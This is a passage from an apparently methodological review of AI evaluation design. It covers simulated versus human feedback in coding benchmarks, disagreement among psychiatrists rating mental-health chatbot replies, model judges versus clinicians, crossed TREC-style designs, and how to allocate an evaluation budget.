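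Han and colleagues checked whether the expert comments gave away the solution. In one comparison, GPT-4's success rate rose from 46.0% to 70.0% after a single expert comment and to 97.9% when it received the reference code itself, so the comments revealed less than the code did. They also found that only 2.5% of GPT-4o's comments mentioned that a reference solution existed. But that check would miss a comment that describes the solution without mentioning its source, as the sample comment about sorting does.

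Miao and colleagues searched 1,000 comments for pieces of the reference code and found almost none at levels 1 to 3. At level 4, where the feedback is supposed to include the correct code, they found it in only 19.5% of o4-mini's comments. Either o4-mini often left the code out, or it rewrote the code in a form the search missed. In the second case, the search may also have missed rewritten code at the lower levels.

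The comparisons with people are small. In the study by Han and colleagues, two evaluators judged comments from the simulated expert and from real users in a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They found 55% of the simulated comments helpful, compared with 35% of the real ones, and thought 25% of the simulated comments and 30% of the real ones read like a human expert's. This is a weak test of realism because the real comments came from ordinary users, who may not have been experts.

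Miao and colleagues collected 50 samples of annotators' comments on code that had failed its tests. GPT-5 improved with these comments, but less than with comments written by o4-mini. The researchers regard the simulated comments as better feedback, because the annotators tended to point out surface problems and rarely diagnosed the cause or prescribed a correction. The result also suggests that an evaluator who uses a simulated expert to predict how a model will do with real colleagues will overestimate the model.

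A human expert can also accept a solution that differs from the reference, whereas a model giving feedback may object to it, as GPT-4 perhaps did in MINT's household tasks. This risk is smaller in programming tasks scored by tests, but the reviewer may still push the model being evaluated to abandon a sound approach.

The simulated expert is therefore closer to a tutor with an answer key than to an experienced programmer, so its results show roughly how far a model can get with help from somebody who already has the solution. The simulated novice is unrealistic in another way, because it bases its comments on accurate error messages, while a real beginner may misread the message or ask for the wrong change. A better test would have several beginners and several professionals comment on the same unfinished programs, to see whether feedback differs more between the groups than within them.

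### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Tests can show whether an expert's programming advice worked, but the experts in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) had no such check. Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 replies from four chatbots to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and eating disorders. After a 90-minute session discussing the scales and practising on examples, they rated eight qualities from 1 to 5, without knowing which chatbot had written each reply.

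The study reports the intraclass correlation for one psychiatrist, ICC(2,1), and for the average of all three, ICC(2,k). Both count it as error when one psychiatrist rates more harshly than another. The last column applies the Spearman–Brown formula to the single-rater figure to estimate how many raters are needed to reach 0.75, which Jafari and colleagues treat as the start of excellent reliability.

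| Quality of the reply | One psychiatrist | Average of three | Psychiatrists needed for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 8 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | 12 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 12 |
| Severity of potential harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | 14 |
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | 32 |

An evaluator who mistook 0.223 for the reliability of a single psychiatrist would calculate that 11 psychiatrists were enough to judge boundaries, when the correct calculation gives 32. The estimate of 32 is rough, because only three psychiatrists supplied the data and the 95% interval for single-rater reliability gives a range of 22 to 56.

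Much of the disagreement came from different standards. Psychiatrist A gave an average rating of 4.19 across all scales, B gave 3.76 and C gave 3.64. The largest gap was on boundaries, a five-point scale for how clearly a chatbot explains its limits. A averaged 3.82 on this scale, while C averaged 2.13 and gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2.

Jafari and colleagues also report that when A rated a reply's boundaries as 4, C rated them as 2 in 96% of cases. This is weak evidence of direct opposition because C gave a 2 to 92% of all replies, so knowing A's rating barely helps predict C's. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was −0.203 for boundaries. The researchers interpret this to mean that some psychiatrists scored a reply high when others scored it low. But a constant gap in severity can also make alpha negative. If one rater always gave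 4 and another always gave 2, alpha would be close to −1, even though they never ranked any replies in opposite orders.

If one rater is harsher than another by a constant amount, the gap cancels out when chatbots are compared. But C almost always rated boundaries a 2, so C's ratings add almost nothing to a ranking of chatbots on boundaries, and averaging them with the others makes the differences between chatbots look smaller. The psychiatrists also disagreed more about some chatbots than others. Their ratings on boundaries deviated from the average by 0.92 points for GPT-5 and 0.76 for Grok-4.

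According to the study's abstract, psychiatrists disagreed most about replies on suicide and self-harm. But in the detailed results, replies that might reinforce hallucinations had the highest average deviation, at 0.602 points, followed by those that might support suicidal thoughts, at 0.598. Replies about ADHD had the lowest, at 0.461. The difference between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but small, at 0.14 points.

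### What the psychiatrists wanted

The researchers then interviewed each psychiatrist. Psychiatrist A looked first for anything that could hurt the user, and generally passed replies that avoided harm even if they offered little else. B cared most about whether the user would seek help. A safe reply could fail B's standard if it was so cold that the person would close the chat and not try again. C emphasised culture and context, and doubted that one reply could suit users with very different lives.

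These outlooks help explain how the experts rated boundaries. C gave high marks only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional, because the chatbot could not know how isolated the user was or what other help was available. A was satisfied if the chatbot recommended professional help and did not claim to provide therapy. Both positions are reasonable, and rereading the replies would not settle which is right.

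Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects clinical outlooks rather than measurement error, and that more calibration would not remove it. The interviews support the first claim for boundaries, but the design can't establish it in general. Each psychiatrist rated each reply only once, so the study can't show how often they would have disagreed with themselves. The interviews also came after the ratings, and people can describe their past decisions as more consistent than they were.

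There was also only one psychiatrist for each outlook, so C's strictness could come from an emphasis on culture, a particular reading of the scale, or C's personality. To tell these apart, researchers would need several psychiatrists with each outlook and would have to check whether those who share an outlook agree with each other more than with the rest.

Asking the three psychiatrists two separate questions would probably have avoided some of the dispute about boundaries. The first is whether a reply reminds the user that it comes from an AI, a matter of fact on which they would almost certainly have agreed. The second is whether it should, which they disagree about. A single scale mixes the two, so a reader who sees only C's score of 2 can't tell whether the reminder was missing or inadequate.

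### One clinician, a model judge and a panel

A larger group of clinicians produced similar figures in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026). A language model played users with vulnerabilities such as depression or mania in 810 conversations with nine chatbots. Another model rated how concerning each reply was. To check its ratings, 27 clinicians gave 488 ratings of individual replies.

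Two clinicians' ratings of the same reply had a correlation of 0.41, and a clinician's and the model judge's had a correlation of 0.49. The single-rater ICC among the clinicians was lower, at 0.31, probably because the ICC, unlike a correlation, is reduced when some raters score more harshly than others. The researchers conclude that the judge is at least as reliable as an independent clinician. The 0.08 difference may be due to chance, since each correlation would have a margin of error of about 0.07 even with 488 independent ratings.

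The comparison is at least like with like, because both figures describe agreement with one clinician. Many studies instead compare a model with the average of a panel, and that figure is higher for a purely statistical reason. Averaging removes some of the clinicians' individual errors, so almost any competent judge will agree better with a panel than with one of its members. If r is a judge's correlation with one clinician, and the clinicians' errors are independent, then:

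correlation with the average of k clinicians = r × √(k / (1 + 0.41 × (k − 1)))

| Compared with | Model judge | Another clinician |
|---|---|---|
| One clinician | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Average of 3 clinicians | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Average of 10 clinicians | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Average of a very large panel | 0.77 | 0.64 |

Each row is a fair comparison, and the model leads by 0.08 to 0.13. But if a researcher compared the model with a panel of ten and the clinicians with each other, the correlations would be 0.72 and 0.41, making the model look far better than a clinician. Most of that difference would come from using the panel. A model that correlated less well with the panel than a typical clinician does could still score higher in such a comparison. If its correlation with one clinician were only 0.35, its correlation with the panel of ten would be 0.51, which is still above the clinicians' 0.41.

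The last row also shows that no judge, human or model, could be expected to exceed a correlation of 0.64 with a single clinician, because the rest of each clinician's rating is individual. A correlation of 0.49 is therefore better than it looks. But the calculation treats all individual differences between clinicians as error. If clinicians differ because they have different outlooks, the judge's higher agreement with the panel means only that its ratings are close to the middle of their opinions.

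One psychiatrist from the research team also scored 270 whole conversations and agreed much more closely with the model judge, with an ICC of 0.73. Whole conversations may be easier to judge than single replies. But this psychiatrist had helped write the simulated users' profiles and choose the risks that the judge scored, so may have used a standard closer to the judge's than an outside clinician would.

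### Where experts agree

People with similar training can agree well when the question has an answer they can find. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026) planted ambiguities in business problems. For example, an instruction to review "all new and underperforming channels" could mean only channels that are both new and underperforming, or all channels that are either. Three management academics looked for the planted ambiguities in 15 problems and classified them.

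Any two of the academics gave the same answer 82.2% of the time on average. Their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for three or more raters, was 0.731. They also matched the researchers' answers 86.7% of the time, so they were mostly right. The academics disagreed on four problems and resolved these in meetings with the researchers. Discussion is a sensible remedy because someone may have overlooked a phrase or misapplied a definition.

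The same academics then answered questions that had no correct answer in the text. In one problem, a company's constitution bans features that make users psychologically dependent, while an investor demands that as many users as possible return every day. An expert had to decide which takes priority. Ozturk Birim and colleagues gave each expert a different ten of the 30 problems, so only one person answered each problem. The experts may have disagreed as much as the psychiatrists did, but the researchers could not measure this with one answer per problem. The instructions they call fully resolved reflect one expert's priorities on each problem, and another expert could have resolved them differently.

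Agreement on research code can be even higher. Miao and colleagues had human annotators check 100 of GPT-5's classifications of coding errors, such as syntax errors or misunderstandings of the paper, and the annotators agreed with 98. People can see what went wrong by looking at the code. But if the annotators saw GPT-5's label first, the figure may be too high, because accepting a plausible label is easier than choosing one independently.

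In all of these tasks, the rater can see the evidence and the categories define what to look for. Expertise alone does not produce agreement, since the psychiatrists were experts and still disagreed. Raters can also agree on ratings that are not useful. Bodhwani and colleagues found that satisfaction ratings did not predict success, even though raters agreed on them.

### When to remove disagreement and when to report it

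Training is the right remedy for mistakes that raters would themselves recognise. A rater who misses a failed test, forgets a rule or gives the same reply a 2 one day and a 4 another adds error to the evaluation. If two experts each rate consistently and still disagree after hearing each other's reasons, error is less likely to explain their disagreement.

Some disagreement comes from missing information. Psychiatrist B pointed out that a reply could help one patient and harm another, and that each rater might imagine a different patient. Raters given the same details about the user's age, history and access to care might agree more without changing their views. B also said, "There's no blood test for a good response." The psychiatrists could not see what happened to the user after the reply, and a reply that reassures someone today may delay treatment for years.

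When experts understand the same facts but want different things, more training can do harm. Jafari and colleagues warn that prolonged discussion may lead group members to conform instead of judging independently. The ratings would then look reliable because the panel had adopted one member's standard. Hiring more raters doesn't resolve the disagreement either. It makes the average rating more precise, but that average still depends on how many raters hold each view.

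An average can also hide disagreements that matter when choosing a chatbot. Suppose psychiatrists A and B each give chatbot X a 4 and chatbot Y a 3, while C gives X a 2 and Y a 4. Both chatbots average 3.3, yet every psychiatrist has a clear preference. A service that wants users to keep talking might choose X, and one that worries about users mistaking a chatbot for a therapist might choose Y, but neither could make that choice from the averages alone.

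The problem is harder to ignore when experts give feedback during the test, because nobody can average their comments. Expert A might approve a draft reply, while B might ask for more warmth and C might ask for a reminder that the user is talking to an AI. The chatbot would produce a different final reply for each expert. A chatbot that is good at adding warmth would do best with B's feedback, and one that follows explicit instructions well would do best with C's.

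Jafari and colleagues recommend calculating reliability separately for each quality before combining any ratings, and asking experts to state their clinical outlook before they start. An evaluator could then report results for each outlook, if several experts represent each one. Jafari and colleagues also suggest that when experts strongly disagree, the chatbot should behave more cautiously or a person should review the case. This would be useful for replies about suicide, where experts may disagree about the best answer but all have reason to want a person to review it.

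## How have evaluators weighed fairness against reproducibility?

Experts are expensive and disagree with each other, so many evaluators have looked for cheaper, more consistent feedback. Their stated reasons for their choices show which kind of fairness they had in mind.

### The reasons evaluators gave

Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 write MINT's feedback because people apply inconsistent standards and cost too much, especially for open-source communities. They also gave every model the same prompts and a fixed set of tasks. Earlier researchers had often drawn test questions at random, which made it harder to compare models fairly.

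Consistent standards help evaluators treat models equally, but one person reviewing every model could also provide much of that consistency. GPT-4's advantage is that other laboratories can use it too, at least until OpenAI withdraws it. The cost argument is about access, since a small research group can afford $100 per model more easily than $1,400.

Han and colleagues gave similar reasons for using GPT-4o to provide feedback in their programming benchmark. They accept that it may miss nuances of human feedback, but consider consistency and affordability more important. The weakest model they tested needed 15,905 comments, which cost $215. They estimate that human comments would have cost about $14,792, so GPT-4o cost roughly 1.5% as much. The estimate assumes 96 seconds per comment (from MINT) and the average US private-sector wage of $35.04 an hour. Expert programmers earn more and may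 need longer to read a program, so the real difference is probably larger.

A consistent feedback provider can still favour one system. Han and colleagues had GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B each comment on its own code and the other's. The table shows how many problems the models solved after one round of comments.

| Comments written by | GPT-4o solved | Llama 3.1 70B solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.2% | 65.1% |
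| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.8% | 62.1% |

Llama is slightly ahead when GPT-4o writes the comments and 3.7 points behind when it reviews itself. This 4.6-point swing could be due to chance, but an evaluator who used only one of the two reviewers would have missed it. Han and colleagues present the experiment as evidence that Llama could replace GPT-4o as the reviewer, which would make the benchmark easier to repeat because Llama is an open-weight model.

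For their penetration-testing study, Deng and colleagues instead used certified testers under strict rules to make the evaluation fair and accurate. This approach promotes equal treatment, though the rules left the testers some discretion. It does little to help other laboratories repeat the study, because they would have to hire testers with the same skills. The results also don't show how a beginner would fare with the same chatbot.

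None of the three research teams tested whether their feedback represented different groups of users equally well. Han and colleagues came closest by simulating both novices and experts.

### Replaying recorded feedback

A company can change or retire a stand-in model, so Han and colleagues also made a version of their benchmark that needs no live feedback. For this version, called ConvCodeBench, they saved the attempts of a weak model, CodeLlama 7B, together with the feedback on each attempt. A tested model receives the problem, one of CodeLlama's attempts and the feedback on it, and writes an improved program. In the next round it receives CodeLlama's next attempt, regardless of what it wrote itself:

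live version: next program = model(problem, **its own** last program, feedback on that program)

recorded version: next program = model(problem, **CodeLlama's** last program, feedback on that program)

When evaluators reuse recorded feedback, every model receives the same comments, and the feedback costs nothing after the first recording. They can also run all ten rounds at once, because no round depends on the tested model's earlier answers.

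Han and colleagues chose a weak model for the recording because a strong one leaves too little to correct. They also tried GPT-4, which had solved 92.5% of the problems in the live version with expert comments and all the test results. Starting from GPT-4's attempts, the other 16 models all scored between 92.9% and 94.6%, mostly because of the work GPT-4 had already done. Even CodeLlama 7B scored 93.6%, although it had solved only 55.2% in the live version.

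When the models were tested with CodeLlama's recorded attempts, their rankings correlated with the live rankings at 0.82 to 0.99, depending on the type of feedback and the scoring method. Large changes among the best models are possible even with correlations this high. The table shows the percentage of problems that models solved when given expert comments and all the test results. It covers the five models that did best in the live version and, of the 16 models tested with CodeLlama's recording, the one that did worst there.

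| Model | Live | Recorded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 92.5 | 83.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.8 | 84.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 88.5 | 84.2 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 87.2 | 78.7 |
| GPT-4o | 86.2 | 84.7 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 57.1 | 66.8 |

Across all 16 models, the correlation here is 0.91, and 16 of the 120 pairs change order, including 7 of the 10 pairs among the top five. GPT-4o rises from fifth place to first, and GPT-4's clear lead over it disappears. Four of the top five models are within 1.6 points of each other in the recorded version, too close to rank. The correlation is higher, at 0.96, with a score that gives more credit for early solutions.

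The recorded version measures how well a model uses feedback to repair a program it didn't write. This is a useful skill, but the measurement leaves out the effect of the model's own earlier revisions, which carry over to the next round only in the live version. Qwen1.5 32B, which seemed to have trouble with several kinds of feedback at once, scored almost 10 points higher with the recording, perhaps because its bad revisions didn't carry over. Strong models may lose points with the recording because they can't build on their own better programs.

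By the definition Xuan and colleagues proposed, the recorded version is hardly an interactive evaluation, since a model's answers don't affect what it receives next. It works well for quickly comparing models that differ widely or checking a new model during development, but choosing between two leading models requires live feedback. Developers could also train a model on the published recording, which would raise its score without making it better at using new feedback.

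### Every person with every system

Evaluators who use human feedback can cancel out many of the differences between raters with a crossed design, in which every rater works with every system and the order is balanced across raters. Search-engine researchers used such designs in the 1990s in the interactive track of the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC). A search system's results depended partly on who was searching, just as an agent's results depend partly on who gives it feedback.

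NIST's *TREC-7 Interactive Track Guidelines*, from 1998, asked each research group to compare an experimental system with a control system, using eight topics and at least eight searchers. A searcher had 15 minutes per topic to save newspaper articles that together contained as many different examples as possible, such as uses of robots. Each searcher used one system for four topics and the other system for the other four, and half started with the control system.

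The smallest unit of this design has two searchers and two topics. Suppose searcher 1 always finds 10 percentage points more of the examples than searcher 2, topic 1 is 20 points easier than topic 2, and the experimental system is 5 points better than the control.

| | Topic 1 | Topic 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Searcher 1 | Experimental system: 75% | Control system: 50% |
| Searcher 2 | Control system: 60% | Experimental system: 45% |

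The experimental system averages 60% and the control 55%, which gives the correct difference of 5 points. Each searcher uses each system once, and each topic appears once with each system, so differences between searchers and between topics cancel out. Nobody searches the same topic twice, so a searcher can't carry what they learned about a topic from one system to the other. A single reviewer who tests two agents on the same tasks can't avoid this carryover.

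Some errors remain. If searcher 1 is an expert on topic 1 and scores 8 points higher there, the experimental system's lead grows to 9 points. The TREC-7 design reduces this error by averaging 16 such squares. A searcher may also work better with one of the systems, which doesn't cancel out either but matters less as the number of searchers grows.

The minimum design for comparing two systems requires 64 searches of 15 minutes each, or 16 hours in total. Adding another system means repeating the whole design. This would be a heavy burden for AI evaluators, who may want to add a new model every month.

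The 1997 experiment, TREC-6, had been more ambitious. *Comparing Interactive Information Retrieval Systems Across Sites* (Lagergren and Over, 1998) describes how nine sites tested 12 systems on six topics. Every site also tested the same control system. Unusually good searchers at one site would raise the scores of both systems there, so the researchers could remove the advantage by subtracting the control's score. They aimed to separate the effects of topics, searchers and sites "within an affordable design".

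The topic affected the results most. According to NIST's *Proceedings* (1997), differences between searchers were absent almost as often as they were present. The systems differed significantly as a group, but a follow-up test could not identify any two that differed from each other. A participating group from Rutgers University compared two versions of its own system with only four people each. Searchers found 53% of the examples with one version and 46% with the other, which was not a significant difference either. The balanced design made the comparison between systems fair, but the experiment was too small to rank them.

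The TREC-7 organisers planned no comparison between sites. For TREC-8, according to NIST's *Interactive Track* slides, they randomised the order of topics, which raised the minimum number of searchers from eight to 12. A year later, Hersh and Over's *The TREC-9 Interactive Track Report* again described a design for comparing systems only within a site.

The TREC-8 results show why balancing topics across systems mattered. According to NIST's figures, searchers found an average of 17% of the examples for the hardest topic and 53% for the easiest, while the two systems at any one site differed by only 2 to 5 percentage points. Giving one system the easy topics slightly more often could by itself have decided the comparison.

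Crossed designs can work with few people. In *Using cross-evaluation to evaluate interactive QA systems*, Sun, Kantor and Morse (2011) used statistical methods to remove the effects of users and tasks from a comparison of question-answering systems. They report meaningful results with "a surprisingly small number of subjects". The number of subjects needed depends on how much the systems differ, which evaluators usually don't know before the test.

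### More tasks or more raters

An evaluator with a fixed budget can either cover more tasks or collect responses from more people on each task. Recent studies disagree on how to divide the budget, mainly because they examined different sources of error.

When questions have an answer key, adding more of them usually reduces measurement error. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) examined MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that needs no raters, and attributed about 80% of the variance in scores to differences between questions. Asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a plan that added new questions first and reworded versions later.

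When people's opinions differ, collecting more responses to the same item can be more valuable than adding items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) tested totals of 100 to 50,000 responses, with between 1 and 100 responses per item. Accuracy, which counts only right and wrong labels, needed at least 2,500 responses to reach statistical significance. Mean absolute error, which measures how far apart ratings are, needed only 1,000. The best split of those 1,000 was 100 responses to each of 10 items or 40 responses to each of 25, depending on how the researchers resampled the data. But 10 or 25 items may be too few to represent everything a system has to do.

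Essay scoring falls between these cases. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), reliability improved with more writing tasks and with more raters, and adding a second rater helped more than adding any later one. With two tasks and two raters, reliability was 0.81 for human raters and 0.71 for AI raters.

These studies mostly concern scores for finished work. When raters give feedback to competing systems, adding tasks can't average out a rater's preference for one system. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes the same argument about model judges and calls adding items "futile" for reducing this part of the error.

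The earlier formula for the error of a comparison leads to a rule for dividing the budget. Suppose each rater costs a fixed amount to recruit and train, and each task costs a fixed amount for testing both systems. The error is then smallest when:

raters / tasks = (σ(interaction) / σ(residual)) × √(cost per task / cost per rater)

The earlier assumptions were 5 points for the interaction and 40 for the residual. If training a rater costs 16 times as much as a task, the ratio of raters to tasks is 5/40 × 1/4, or one rater for every 32 tasks. The table shows what an evaluator could buy for $4,000 if a task costs $20 and training costs $320.

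| Raters | Tasks in total | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 184 | 8.2 points |
| 4 | 136 | 6.0 points |
| 8 | 72 | 7.1 points |

Four raters give the most precise comparison, although they cover 48 fewer tasks than a single rater would. Three or five raters would do almost as well. The evaluator should hire more raters if training them is cheap, as it may be for people who play ordinary customers, but fewer may be better if the job requires a psychiatrist.

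### Simulators first, then people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*, Zhou and colleagues recommend using both simulated users and people. Evaluators would first use simulated users to compare agents broadly. People would then complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks covering every domain, and the evaluators would report whether the ranking of agents and the main conclusions stayed the same.

Zhou and colleagues add that agreement among several simulators makes it less likely that a result depends on one model or prompt. Checking for agreement is a sensible precaution, since changing the simulator can move scores by several points. But simulators can share faults, such as volunteering too much information, so their agreement can't replace the human check.

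The case for this design is that it uses people only for what simulated users can't show. Simulated users can go through hundreds of tasks overnight and repeat them for each new agent, but they are hard to make realistic enough to replace people. When Zhou and colleagues wrote a persona prompt based on their own findings, some behaviours became more human, but calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points on a sample of 50 tasks.

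Zhou and colleagues give no price for the combined design, but we can estimate it roughly. Suppose an evaluator compares ten agents on 165 tasks with five simulators. At about 14 cents per conversation, the price in τ²-Bench, the 8,250 conversations would cost about $1,200. If people then repeat 40 of the tasks with each agent, at 15 minutes per conversation, the 400 conversations would take 100 hours. That would cost another $1,200 for participants who earn $12 an hour, or $10,000 for experts who charge $100 an hour. Having people do all 165 tasks instead would cost about $5,000 at the lower rate or $41,000 at the higher one. The combined design would save a modest amount for customer service and much more for expert work.

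Forty tasks per agent are too few to confirm a close ranking. If two agents have true success rates of 60% and 70% with human users, the worse one would come out ahead in about one in six tests of this size. An evaluator would need about 350 conversations per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Reports that a ranking "held" or "changed" should include margins of error, and evaluators should run extra human conversations with the agents they most need to tell apart.

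The human conversations can also correct the simulated scores:

corrected score = simulated score on all tasks + (human score − simulated score on the shared tasks)

Suppose an agent scores 78% with simulated users overall, but on the shared tasks it scores 80% with simulated users and 65% with people. Subtracting the 15-point gap gives a corrected score of 63%. Correcting each agent separately also adjusts for a simulator's bias towards some agents, although a correction from only 40 conversations is imprecise. If each person worked with several agents in a crossed order, differences between participants would have less effect.

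The proposal specifies which tasks people should repeat, but a study can cover every domain and level of difficulty and still leave out many kinds of users. The participants in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* were mostly English speakers in the United States, and Zhou and colleagues recommend testing whether conclusions hold for other groups. If speakers of African American Vernacular English made up a tenth of the human sample, the 11-point gap reported in *Lost in Simulation* would lower the overall success rate by only about 1 point, and the ranking of agents might not change.

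Finding a gap of that size would take about 300 conversations from each group, far more than a small random sample would contain. The evaluator therefore has to recruit those users deliberately and report their results separately. This costs more, but without it the human check could confirm a ranking without revealing that every agent on the list serves some people badly.

The table compares the main designs.

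| Design | Equal treatment of systems | Repeatability | Realism | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live stand-in model | Same provider for all, but it may favour some systems | High while the model is available | Uncertain without a check against people | Low |
| Recorded feedback | Identical feedback for all | Very high | Low, because the feedback is on another model's work | Very low |
| One trained person | Same person for all, but with possible drift and favouritism | Low | Real feedback, but only one person's | Moderate |
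| Crossed design with several people | Constant differences between people cancel out, and favouritism shrinks with more people | Moderate, since others can repeat it with new people | High if the people resemble the users | High |
| Simulators, then a smaller human test | The human test can reveal strong favouritism | High for the simulated part, moderate for the rest | Fairly high for the groups included | Moderate |
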